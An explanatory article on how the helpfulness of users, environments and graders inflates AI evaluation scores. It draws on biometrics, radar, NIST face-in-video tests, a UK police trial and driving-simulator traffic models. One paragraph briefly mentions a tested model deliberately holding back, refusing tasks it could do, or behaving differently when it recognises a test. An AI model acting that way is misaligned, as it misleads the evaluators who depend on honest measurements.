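# Cooperative and non-cooperative counterparts in AI evaluation

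## What "cooperative" means in sensing, and how it applies to AI tests

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does a job. Most evaluations also need a counterpart, which is anyone or anything the system has to deal with or be judged by. A chatbot for bank customers needs a customer to talk to. A program that shops online needs a shop, and a person or another program to decide whether it made the right purchase. Counterparts differ in how much they help. One customer may give her account number before being asked, another may have misplaced it, and occasionally the caller is a thief using someone else's.

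The help raises the score, so if the customers in a test are more obliging than a bank's real customers, the test overstates how well the chatbot will do at the bank, by an amount unknown until someone measures it. Engineers who build sensors encountered this problem long before AI developers did. In biometrics, radar and space robotics, they distinguish cooperative subjects from non-cooperative ones and do not expect a result for one group to hold for the other. Designers of AI tests seldom report scores that way, although the customers, websites and graders in their tests all have some level of cooperativeness, often one that nobody chose.

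### Biometrics: awareness, willingness, behaviour

A biometric system recognises people automatically from traits such as fingerprints, faces or voices. NSTC's *Biometrics Glossary* (2006), which a subcommittee of the US National Science and Technology Council wrote for general readers, lists four kinds of user. A cooperative user willingly gives the system what it needs, like a worker who submits a fingerprint to clock in. An indifferent user knows about the sensor and neither helps nor hinders it, like someone who looks in the general direction of a camera without looking into it or avoiding it. A non-cooperative user does not know about the capture; the glossary's example is a traveller whose face a camera records in an airport security line. An uncooperative user tries to prevent the capture; the example is a detainee who mutilates a finger so that nobody can match the print.

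In ordinary English "non-cooperative" and "uncooperative" are near enough the same word. In this glossary one means ignorance and the other resistance.

Patrick Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides subjects into three kinds. He told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that cooperative subjects knowingly look straight at the camera, as they would for a passport photo. Non-cooperative subjects may stand at an angle to it, with part of the face hidden. Uncooperative subjects cover up with sunglasses and baseball caps, and they are the hardest to identify. NIST has tested face recognition in video on the middle group. The programme's web page, *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, describes them as "generally neither cooperative nor actively uncooperative". Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face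 Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, add that these people are mostly oblivious to the cameras, so someone who has noticed the camera and does not care still belongs in Grother's middle group. NSTC would call that person "indifferent" rather than "non-cooperative".

So whether a person is called "cooperative" can depend on what they know, want or do. For example, a traveller who does not know a camera is there might happen to look directly into it, producing a picture as good as a posed one. She is non-cooperative by NSTC's definition because she is unaware. By Grother's description, she behaves like a cooperative subject, but not knowingly.

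*Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), the international standard vocabulary for biometrics, excludes covert settings, so the word does not apply to her. The standard defines its terms by motivation. A cooperative subject wants the capture to succeed, an uncooperative subject wants it to fail, and an indifferent subject is unconcerned. Awareness has a separate term, "cognizant", and there is no entry for "non-cooperative". According to the notes, recognition can succeed without any cooperation, and a willing subject without training can perform the task badly. The meaning of "cooperative" also varies slightly within the standard. One entry requires only motivation, while another requires the subject to work actively in accordance with stated directions, which an eager person who has misread the directions does not do. According to the standard, judging whether somebody is cooperative "requires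 interpretation".

Micheals, Stanton and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Definitions for Usability Studies in Biometrics*, go furthest in pulling these things apart. For them cooperation depends on willingness alone. Whether the person knows about the capture, whether the person does what the task requires, and whether the system obtains the data it needs are further questions with their own terms. They illustrate the last two with four people, each told to place the four fingers of the left hand on a scanner:

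- Participant A does so and the scanner accepts the image.
- Participant B does so and the scanner rejects it.
- Participant C puts down the right hand, and the scanner, which cannot tell hands apart, accepts it.
- Participant D is distracted, does nothing, and the system times out.

All four may be willing. The definition gives odd results in some cases. An impostor who willingly presents false fingerprints at a border makes a cooperative presentation, while a captured suspect who gives his fingerprints reluctantly makes an uncooperative one, even if the prints are clear.

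Loose vocabulary has caused practical problems in this field. At a 2026 workshop, James Wayman, the principal UK expert in the group that maintains the ISO vocabulary, recalled that a very large country's tender for a national identification system failed in the 1990s, meaning that all the vendors wrote back "What is this?" The story comes from Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*. Wayman expects a new edition of the standard in 2027, with 30 or 40 more terms.

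Behaviour is the only workable basis for classifying counterparts in AI tests. A language model that plays a customer has instructions, but no motive that a test designer could establish, and a website has neither awareness nor willingness. Here, a counterpart is cooperative when it acts in ways that make it easier for the tested system to succeed, whether or not anyone intends this. It is non-cooperative when it pursues its own ends (or, for a website, its owner's) without trying to help or hinder the system, and uncooperative when it actively resists, evades or exploits the system. By these definitions, the traveller who glances into the hidden camera is cooperative during the glance, and so is the reluctant suspect once his fingers lie flat on the glass. NSTC's indifferent and non-cooperative users fall into one class, because what they know affects the classification only if it changes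 what they do.

These categories lie on a scale, with no sharp borders between them. Grother and colleagues write that cooperation "is not all-or-nothing", since a video screen near the camera can make people look towards it and so get some cooperation from people who never agreed to pose.

### Radar and spacecraft

In radar, whether an aircraft is cooperative depends on the equipment it carries, not on the pilot's wishes. Primary radar sends out pulses of radio energy and picks up the reflections. The delay of the echo gives the distance and the position of the rotating antenna gives the bearing, but the echo does not identify the aircraft. ICAO's *AFI Surveillance Strategy* (2011), a draft plan for Africa and the Indian Ocean from the UN's civil aviation agency, classes this as a non-cooperative system. Secondary radar is cooperative because it relies on a transponder aboard the aircraft,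 which answers the ground station's interrogation with the altitude and an identity code entered by the crew. The ground station subtracts the transponder's fixed reply delay when it calculates the distance. Some systems rely even more on the aircraft, which computes its own position, usually from satellite navigation, and broadcasts it to anyone with a receiver.

This kind of cooperation makes identification possible. From the late 1970s, many air navigation services stopped using primary radar for aircraft en route, mainly because it was expensive and could not identify what it detected. According to ICAO, primary radar remains useful in busy areas around airports, where it detects intruders that have no transponder. A controller with only secondary radar would see an orderly display that didn't show the intruder.

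Military systems for telling friend from foe use the same exchange of question and reply. A correct reply confirms a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. To identify it, engineers compare its radar signature with a database of known aircraft, a technique they call non-cooperative target identification. Usage varies here too. SKYbrary, an online aviation reference, calls surveillance "uncooperative" when it doesn't depend on systems aboard the aircraft. The word therefore covers a light aircraft that never had a transponder, whereas NSTC reserved it for the detainee with the mutilated finger.

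Spacecraft engineers face the problem when one vehicle approaches another and must keep estimating the other's position and orientation. A cooperative docking target carries markers or reflectors in known places and uses its attitude control to hold steady. A dead satellite or spent rocket stage does neither, and it may be tumbling. The Japanese company Astroscale has flown missions to both kinds of target. In 2021, its ELSA-d spacecraft released a small satellite that the company had fitted with a magnetic docking plate, then recaptured it in orbit. Its ADRAS-J spacecraft, launched in February 2024, went to the upper stage of a Japanese H-IIA rocket, about 11 metres long, which had been in orbit since 2009. The stage had no docking aids, sent no position data and could not hold itself steady. ADRAS-J had to find it from rough ground-based tracking and then close in with its own sensors.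 By the end of 2024, it had come within about 15 metres.

The rocket stage lacked the fittings and behaviour that make a target easy to dock with, but it was not actively resisting. Much of what an AI system meets outside a test is similar, in that it is neither designed to suit the system nor meant to defeat it.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An evaluation has a tested model, a task, an environment, a grader and, in many cases, a user. The tested model is commonly a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A model combined with software that lets it use tools and take actions is called an agent. The task is a goal and a starting situation. The user is the person the model serves. Human participants are slow and expensive, so designers often replace them with a simulated user, which is a second language model instructed to play the customer, patient or client. The environment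 is whatever the tested model acts on, such as files, a database, a website or a simulated road. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded, and the success rate is the share of tasks that the grader counts as completed.

The designers mean to study the model and the task. Unplanned help comes from the user, the environment and the grader. Suppose a company tests an agent that books dental appointments by chat at an invented clinic. The simulated patient works from a card that gives a name, a date of birth, a complaint and three free afternoons, and its first message includes all these details, correctly spelled. A real patient might write that a tooth hurts and then not answer for an hour. The designer wrote the card so that every run would start from the same facts. As a side effect, the agent didn't have to ask questions.

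The environment is the clinic's appointment book. The designer has frozen a copy of it to make the test repeatable, so no other patient can take the Tuesday slot while the agent compares it with Thursday's. The grader is a short program that checks only for a booking in the patient's name on one of her free afternoons. It records a success even if the agent has booked a cleaning when she needs a filling, an error that a real receptionist would notice and the patient would eventually discover.

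Fixed facts, frozen data and automatic checks are deliberate choices that make a test cheap enough to run thousands of times and consistent enough to compare one model with another. A test can also accidentally make a task harder, as when a grading program accepts only one date format and marks a correct booking as a failure. The overall score combines accidental help in one part of a test with accidental hindrance in another, so a plausible success rate is no evidence that either is absent.

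The cooperation gap is the difference between a system's score with a cooperative counterpart and its score with a less cooperative one on the same task. A designer could estimate the dental agent's gap by running every booking twice, once with the patient who recites the card and once with a patient who gives each fact only when the agent asks for it.

### Weighting scores by the mix of counterparts

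A gap of 20 points is a serious matter for a service whose users are mostly unhelpful and a small one for a service that hardly ever meets such people. To turn scores at different levels of cooperation into a forecast, one needs to know how common each level is in use. The forecast is then a weighted average:

expected score in use = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *p* is the share of encounters at a given level of cooperation, *s* is the system's score at that level, and the shares add up to one. In an ordinary test, where every counterpart cooperates, the cooperative share is one and every other share is zero.

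The figures in this example are invented. Two agents, A and B, do the same customer-service work, and a tester has scored each with all three kinds of user. In actual use, 60% of encounters are with cooperative users, 30% with non-cooperative users and 10% with uncooperative users.

| | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Uncooperative | Expected score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
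| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 68 |
| Agent B | 75 | 70 | 50 | 71 |

The sum is 48 + 18 + 2 = 68 for agent A and 45 + 21 + 5 = 71 for agent B. A buyer who saw only the cooperative column, where A leads by five points, would choose A and get the agent that does worse on the job.

Agent A's lead over B depends on the share of cooperative users. A scores 5 points higher than B with cooperative users, 10 lower with non-cooperative users and 30 lower with uncooperative ones. If there are three non-cooperative users for each uncooperative one, as in the example, A trails by an average of 15 points among these less helpful users. A then leads overall only if cooperative users make up more than three quarters of all encounters. With no uncooperative users, the threshold falls to two thirds. A cooperative test gives the right ranking for any mix if one agent leads at every level of cooperation, or if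 both agents lose the same number of points as cooperation falls, though in the second case it still overstates how well both perform.

The formula is simple arithmetic, but its inputs are hard to get right. The shares have to describe encounters rather than people, because a single persistent fraudster may account for hundreds of conversations. The scores have to come from tasks like those that each kind of user brings. The shares may also depend on the system, because people who discover that an agent gives way under pressure will come back and press it. Grother and colleagues similarly advise anyone installing face recognition to assess beforehand how easily people can evade it and what proportion of searches will concern someone in the database. They add that evasion can be completely effective, and that its likelihood may be reason enough not to install the system.

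Any average can hide poor performance in rare cases. Agent A's score of 20 with uncooperative users lowers its average only slightly, because such users make up a tenth of the traffic. If each of those failures hands money to a thief, the owner should look at that score separately, or weight encounters by their stakes as well as their frequency.

### Difficulty, data and the tested model's own effort

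A drop in scores when a system is put to use does not prove that the test had cooperative counterparts, because the task may have become harder or the kind of data may have changed. According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, how much a fingerprint or face image contributes to recognition depends on the "character" of the source (features that nobody can control during the capture, such as scars or a drooping eyelid), the fidelity of the recorded sample, and how well the person's presentation conformed to what the system requires. Character corresponds roughly to task difficulty, fidelity to the quality and kind of data, and conformance to cooperation.

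A patient who needs two treatments from different dentists in a fixed order gives the dental agent a harder task, no matter how helpful she is. Patients who send voice messages, or who write in a language the designers never tried, change the data. Cooperation changes when the same patient, with the same toothache and language, gives information only when the agent asks for it. To measure the effect of cooperation, a tester has to vary only the patient's conduct.

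In the field, uncooperative behaviour and poor recording conditions tend to occur together. People who are not posing for a camera are usually also moving, further away and badly lit, so comparing passport photographs with airport video mixes the effects of behaviour with those of blur, low resolution and compression. The ISO categories overlap as well, because the standard lists the subject's behaviour among the factors that affect fidelity. Typing errors in a chat are similarly ambiguous, since they might be a sign of haste, which the patient could remedy, or simply the way the clinic's patients write. A workable rule is to ask what the counterpart could have supplied at the time. A patient who knows which medicine she takes but leaves it out is giving less help, whereas if she does not know, the booking is harder however willing she is to help.

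Difficulty and cooperation can also interact. Booking a routine check-up takes little more than a name and a day, so the agent can manage even if the patient says little. An appointment that depends on allergies, insurance and earlier treatment may fail without her help. A cooperation gap measured on easy tasks may therefore not hold for hard ones, and if difficulty and cooperation interact strongly, the formula needs a separate score for each combination.

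"Cooperation" sometimes also refers to whether the tested model tries, which is a separate matter. A model may hold back on purpose, refuse a task it could do, or behave differently because it recognises a test. These are facts about the system under test, and a more helpful patient does not remove them. An agent that refuses on principle to handle medical bookings will score zero however helpful the patient is. Fingerprint readers do not hold back on purpose, which may be why the biometric vocabularies have terms for the subject's willingness but none for the machine's. In AI tests, the patient's cooperation can affect the model's behaviour, since a patient who gives her date of birth, her complaint and three free afternoons in one flawless message may lead the model to recognise the test.

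## Face recognition of people who are not posing for a camera

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one stored portrait. Software that searches video of a station concourse for wanted people has a harder job. Nobody in the video has said who they are, so the software must compare each face with every portrait in a database. Most faces have no correct match because most travellers are not in the database. The travellers also have no reason to look at the camera.

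### One-to-many search and its two kinds of error

Engineers call the database a gallery and the people in it "enrolled". The software finds the faces in the video, follows each one from frame to frame and reduces it to a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It compares that template with every enrolled person's template, gives each comparison a similarity score, and ranks the best matches. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software raises an alert only for scores at or above it.

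Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, give an example in which an enrolled woman, Marcia, walks through a clip. The software loses track of her twice and so searches for her three times. Two of the searches rank someone else first, with scores of about 3, and the third ranks Marcia first, with 4.498. At a threshold of 4, the software identifies only Marcia. At 5 it would miss her, and at 2.5 it would also name two other women.

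Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The better setting depends on how many of the people passing the camera are enrolled. Almost everyone who walks into a gym is a member, so the owner can set a low threshold and accept letting in an occasional stranger. Grother and colleagues estimate that one camera at a station may film about 10,000 people a day, almost none of them wanted. A German trial at Mainz railway station in 2007 aimed for one false alarm per thousand searches. At that rate, a camera filming 10,000 people a day would flag ten innocent people daily, so surveillance usually needs an even higher threshold, which means more misses. Detectives with a single clip of a bank robbery can do without a threshold and look through the candidates themselves.

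Larger galleries worsen the trade-off between misses and false alarms, because each added portrait might resemble someone by chance. On one set of concourse video, Grother and colleagues held false alarms at ten and enlarged the gallery from 480 people to 48,000. The best algorithm's miss rate rose from 20% to 35%.

### The 2015 video evaluation

Those figures come from the first round of NIST's Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE). Sixteen companies submitted 36 algorithms in December 2015, and NIST published the results in March 2017. The companies never saw the test footage, which came from seven settings, including a boarding gate, a sports arena, transport concourses and television news. Nobody had told the people in the footage to make themselves easier to recognize.

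Video causes problems even before matching begins, when an algorithm has to detect the faces. A scene may contain no faces or a dozen, at different sizes and angles, and taller people may block some of them. Movement blurs faces, and compression removes detail. In the sports arena footage, the number of faces detected differed by a factor of 20 across algorithms. Nobody knew the true number of faces, so NIST reported a count of false alarms instead of the usual rate.

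The choice of algorithm made the most difference. At the boarding gate, the easiest setting, algorithms failed to rank the right person first in anywhere from under 1% to over 40% of searches. Camera placement had the second-largest effect. In the sports arena, lowering a camera from 2.44 metres to 1.83 cut the miss rate of 3M Cogent's algorithm from 63% to 43%, but that of NEC, the Japanese company with the most accurate software, only from 15% to 13%. Misses fell even though the people in the arena queue were no more cooperative. Comparing the gate with the concourse doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation either, because the cameras, the light and the walking routes differ along with the behaviour.

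### The loading-bridge experiment

In one part of the evaluation, the experimenters deliberately changed people's behaviour. They used a replica of an aircraft boarding bridge, with one camera on the ceiling and one on each wall. The 354 volunteers walked through in eight groups of 42 to 51, and each group did so twice, about half an hour apart. The gallery held posed portraits of all the volunteers and 126 other people.

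Four groups walked through freely. For the other four, staff blocked the far end so that a queue formed. A screen hung just above the ceiling camera, so the camera had a nearly frontal view of anyone who looked at the screen. The screen was off for four groups. Two groups saw and heard a video of about six people taking turns to greet them, and two saw live video of themselves, a "digital mirror".

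The table gives miss rates for the ceiling camera, with the threshold set to allow ten false alarms. Grother and colleagues report the screen and the queue as separate comparisons, with slightly different sets of algorithms.

| | NEC | Eyedea | Toshiba | 3M Cogent | Hisign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the screen (walking freely)** | | | | | |
| Screen off | 26% | 46% | 56% | 53% | |
| Live video of the walkers | 20% | 40% | 54% | 45% | |
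| Video of people greeting them | 10% | 26% | 33% | 20% | |
| **Effect of the queue (screen off)** | | | | | |
| Walking freely | 17% | 46% | | 53% | 54% |
| Queue stalled | 9% | 27% | | 23% | 36% |

NEC and 3M Cogent had roughly 60% fewer misses when greeters were present, and Eyedea and Toshiba had about 40% fewer. Nobody had asked the volunteers to look up, but they did, presumably because someone was talking to them, and this made their behaviour cooperative.

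The live video also attracted attention, but people who saw themselves on the screen waved and pulled faces. Recognition software is sensitive to expression, and the gallery contained conventional frontal portraits, so the passengers' antics offset some of the benefit of their looking up. A designer who measured only how many people looked at the screen would have overrated the live video.

Stalling the queue helped by keeping people in view for longer, since the software needed only one good image of each face. At any given moment, the view was often worse than with people walking freely, because those in line often looked down or away and those in front hid the faces of those behind. Processing also took up to three times as long. It is debatable whether this counts as cooperation, since a blocked exit, rather than the passengers' own choice, kept them in view.

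The experiment's design implies that only about 45 people walked freely past the greeters, and about 45 others past the mirror. A six-point difference between groups of that size could easily be chance, so the evidence that the mirror helped at all is weak. The drop with the greeters, 16 points for NEC and 33 for 3M Cogent, is much harder to attribute to chance. The algorithms' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all searched the same video of the same people. The lowest miss rate, under 4%, was for a version of NEC's software with the screen on and the queue stalled. It came from 88 people, and Grother and colleagues calculate that it supports only a claim that the true rate is below 10%.

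With free walkers and the screen off, NEC's miss rate is 26% in one comparison and 17% in the other, and the difference is not explained. NEC submitted three versions of its algorithm, and the two comparisons may have used different ones. The change within each comparison is therefore safer to quote than a combined drop from 26% to 9%.

The ranking of the algorithms changed with the passengers' behaviour. Eyedea did better than 3M Cogent, 46% to 53%, when people walked past a blank screen, but worse when the greeters appeared or the queue stalled. The margins amount to only a few people, but a buyer who tested both products on cooperative passengers could well have picked the wrong one for a crowd that doesn't cooperate.

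An operator who cannot get passengers to look up can install more cameras. With the screen off, combining the ceiling camera with the two on the walls cut NEC's miss rate from 26% to 16%. The greeters brought a larger gain, and Grother and colleagues judge that a good screen is almost certainly cheaper than extra cameras. They note that extra cameras may still matter for covert installations, where a talking screen would reveal the surveillance.

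### What changed by 2024

NIST ran the evaluation again in 2024, with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. Hom and colleagues presented results at a conference in April 2025, comparing the best miss rate from each round on six of the original video sets.

| Video set | People enrolled | False alarms allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
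| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The people in these videos were no more cooperative in 2024 than in 2015, so the gains came from the software. These gains also limit how large the cooperation gap can still be, because cooperation can at best reduce misses to zero, and the gap therefore cannot exceed the miss rate for people who are not cooperating. On the concourse set, the gap for the best algorithm can be at most five percentage points, compared with a possible 35 in 2015. At the boarding gate and in the luggage area, almost no gap remains.

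So a cooperation gap need not last. It is unknown how far the gap has closed on the loading bridge, because the comparison omits that set and NIST has not reported a new test with and without the greeters. The table also shows only the best algorithm on each set, and a customer who buys a weaker one will have a larger gap. ROC (2024), one of the developers that took part, told NIST that errors on unposed images were still falling fast. It urged NIST to make FIVE part of its continuous testing so that results would not have to wait for another special round.

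The best algorithm still missed one in five people in the video journalism set. The footage shows celebrities, often turned well to the side, and the gallery images are unposed too. In the other five sets, the gallery contains posed portraits, so each enrolled person cooperated once, when the portrait was taken. A posed portrait makes recognition easier, but a police force whose only picture of a suspect comes from social media does not have one.

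The new round also included video from much greater distances, where warm air distorts the image. With 48,000 people enrolled and false alarms held to 1%, recognition was possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. Because the people in this test were cooperative, the drop at long range is due to the limits of optics and air and is not part of the cooperation gap.

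All of this comes from conference slides. NIST scheduled a public report for release by early 2025 on the project's web page, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), and Hom and colleagues later gave a date of mid-2025. In May 2026 the page still did not list a report. Without one, outsiders cannot see how the other algorithms performed on each set or how uncertain the figures are.

### The argument over near-perfect scores

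Vendors more often quote a different NIST benchmark, which searches still photographs against galleries of up to 12 million people. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher of the University of Oxford argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (2025) that scores from such tests, as high as 99.95%, are weak evidence of performance on the street. They say the images, mostly police mugshots with 14% from webcams at service desks, are too clean. They also say the galleries are small compared with the hundreds of millions of faces that some systems search, and that the people in the test data do not match the populations that police scan.

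Only the first complaint concerns cooperation, and even there the researchers group masks and averted faces with rain and motion blur. They also cite an independent review of live face recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. That figure is a share of alerts, whereas a miss rate is a share of enrolled people and a false alarm rate is a share of everyone else. When very few passers-by are wanted, a system can have a tiny false alarm rate and still produce mostly wrong alerts, so the review does not by itself contradict the benchmark.

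No vendor or testing body appears to have answered the article directly, but their positions are on record. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced a top result in the still-photograph benchmark a year later and described the test as "operationally relevant". The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), an earlier defence by a trade body, cites an Amazon test that used 850,000 images and a 99% confidence threshold and produced no false matches for members of Congress. Such a threshold protects innocent people, but the result does not show how many wanted people the software would miss at that setting.

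Oosto, which sells face recognition for surveillance cameras, argued in 2022 that NIST's still-photograph test does not apply to video surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*. In 2023 IPVM, which tests surveillance products, found that systems often fell short of advertised accuracies of 99% or more. An IPVM engineer blamed "idealized or simplified testing environments" in an email quoted in Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions*.

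In 2017, NIST's own testers, Grother and colleagues, called the habit of stating performance as a single number erroneous and often misleading, and warned that a laboratory test cannot fully predict performance in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in a thousand for people who cooperate under controlled conditions, and describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. The benchmark scores are sound measurements of performance on posed or nearly posed photographs, and the dispute is mostly about people who quote them for other conditions.

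### A police trial in London and Cardiff

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested live face recognition on real streets. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, and the Home Office paid for the study through the Metropolitan Police. In July and August 2022, 405 participants aged 12 to 76, mostly film extras but also some police cadets, mingled with the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each participant's badge after every pass, so the testers knew who should have appeared in the video and when. The testers later ran the recordings through the version of NEC's software that the police used, with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs plus portraits of the participants.

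In about 4,000 passes, the software recognised the participant 89% of the time at its default threshold of 0.60. When the testers ran the recordings with slightly stricter rules for which faces to process, the figure was 85%. Under those stricter rules, the effect of the threshold was plain:

| Threshold | Participants recognised | Passes with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
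| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |

A smaller watchlist produces fewer false matches. For a watchlist of 10,000 images, close to the size London's police had used, Mansfield estimates one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at the default threshold. At that rate, the estimated 38,000 people who passed the cameras on the trial's busiest day would have set off about six false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist had been in that crowd, the system would have found about nine of them, and two in five of its alerts would have been false.

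The same participants also posed for photographs, including selfies and casual snapshots. In roughly 4,000 searches with these pictures, the software ranked the right person first every time. That 100% is not directly comparable with the 89% from the street, because the photo searches used no threshold. Only 13 of them gave the correct match a score below 0.653, so a threshold at that level would have missed about 0.3% of the posed pictures. The street video produced 11% misses at the default threshold and 21% at a stricter threshold of 0.64.

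Posing accounts for only part of that difference. Photographers usually retook blurred pictures, while the video had compression faults and many participants wore sunglasses in the heat. The software also did worse in crowds, recognising 91% of participants when 70 or fewer people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when it was busier. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77% of participants shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the view. Shorter people in a crowd can be missed this way even if they are willing to be recognised.

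The participants were slightly more helpful than an ordinary crowd. Staff told them to walk normally and that they need not look at the camera, but asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached it. Mansfield acknowledges that real passers-by hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, and explains that the study was about the faces the system processed. The 89% is therefore probably too high for a street where people are reading messages. The custody-style portraits were also at most a day or two old, which made them easier to match than photographs taken years before.

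Neither NIST round measured people who try to avoid recognition. NIST listed the detection of evasion as out of scope when it announced the programme in 2014, and Hom and colleagues list it as out of scope again for 2024. Effective evasion requires knowing where the cameras are, since otherwise a person would have to hide their face all the time. Someone who knows where the cameras are can evade them in a way that looks exactly like inattention. Grother and colleagues describe a traveller who wants to overstay a visa and sends a confederate to board the flight instead. The confederate looks down at a phone on the loading bridge, the camera misses the face, and the passenger list shows that the visa holder has left the country.

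## Driving simulators in which other cars give way

A self-driving car affects the people around it, unlike face recognition software, which has no effect on the people in a recording. When the car changes lanes, the driver behind may brake, speed up to close the gap or fail to notice, and the outcome depends partly on what that driver does. A simulator therefore needs a model of how other drivers react.

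Most of the tests described here evaluate only the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The simulator gives the planner the position of every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic cone, so these tests do not cover the cameras or the software that interprets their images.

### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) presents nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts at a moment in a recording, and the planner then drives in place of the human for 15 seconds.

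nuPlan comes with two kinds of traffic. In replay mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. In reactive mode, the other cars keep to the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead, using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists stay on replay even then, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Other researchers have since added learned traffic, in which a neural network trained on recordings moves the other cars, much as language models play the users in chatbot tests.

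The score, given here from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of marks for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and leaving enough time to avoid a collision. Serious faults multiply this average by a factor below one. A collision that is the planner's fault halves the score or reduces it to zero, and leaving the drivable area always reduces it to zero.

### Replayed cars that cannot brake

Suppose the human in the recording drove at 12 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The planner being tested drives the same car at 10 metres per second. A real driver behind it would slow down a little, but the replayed car keeps to its recorded speed, closes the gap by two metres every second and hits the tested car after seven and a half seconds.

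Karnchanachari and colleagues call such events "false collisions" and cite them as a reason for adding reactive traffic. nuPlan penalises only collisions that it attributes to the planner, so many rear-end hits should not lower the planner's score. Blame is harder to assign when a replayed car merges into a space that was empty in the recording but now contains the tested car.

The benchmark's simplest planner, which drives straight ahead at a constant speed, scored 32 with replayed traffic and 37 with IDM traffic. A planner that itself uses the IDM formula rose from 73 to 76, while two neural planners each lost a point. These differences suggest that the unfair penalty was small on average and fell mainly on planners that drive unlike the recorded human, although the scores don't count false collisions directly.

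For the same reason, replay can overstate how well a planner trained to imitate recorded drivers performs, since the traffic fits the path the human took. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on a planner of the same name, reports that imitation planners scored 85 to 90 in replay but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic, having trained only with unresponsive traffic.

### A cut-in worked by hand

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the difference in speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap:

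acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²]

*d* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed, *a* is the maximum acceleration and *b* is a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap *d* is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the car's speed multiplied by a following time *T*, and an allowance that grows when the car is closing quickly on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car accelerates towards *v*₀. When the actual gap is much smaller than the desired one, that term dominates and the car brakes.

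In this example, the tested car pulls out at 5 m/s, 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. If both hold their speed, they collide in two seconds. The example uses *v*₀ = 10 m/s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s², *s*₀ = 2 m and *T* = 1 s for the follower.

*d* = 2 + 10 + (10 × 5)/(2√2) = 29.7 m

acceleration = 1 × [1 − 1 − (29.7/10)²] = −8.8 m/s²

That is about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. The formula contains no reaction time, so the follower starts braking at once. With the formula recalculated as the cars move, the follower slows to about 6.4 m/s within a second and the gap never drops below six metres, so the simulator records no collision.

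A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 2.5 metres left and must then brake at 5 m/s². One who looks at a phone for two seconds hits the tested car. The planner made the same poor decision each time, but with the IDM follower that decision has little or no consequence. Treiber and colleagues designed the formula to be collision-free, and in an emergency it brakes harder than necessary. They also limited it to situations where lane changes do not matter, so a cut-in on a city street is well outside its original purpose.

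IDM cars can also be less helpful than people. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM cars do not perceive vehicles in adjacent lanes. A human who sees an indicator flashing may slow down and leave room, but an IDM car does not react until the other car is in its lane, and then it brakes too hard. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) show an IDM car always taking the right of way at a junction, while cars in their learned traffic yield as a person would. Replacing IDM traffic with more realistic traffic could therefore raise or lower a planner's score.

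### Rescoring the planners with learned traffic

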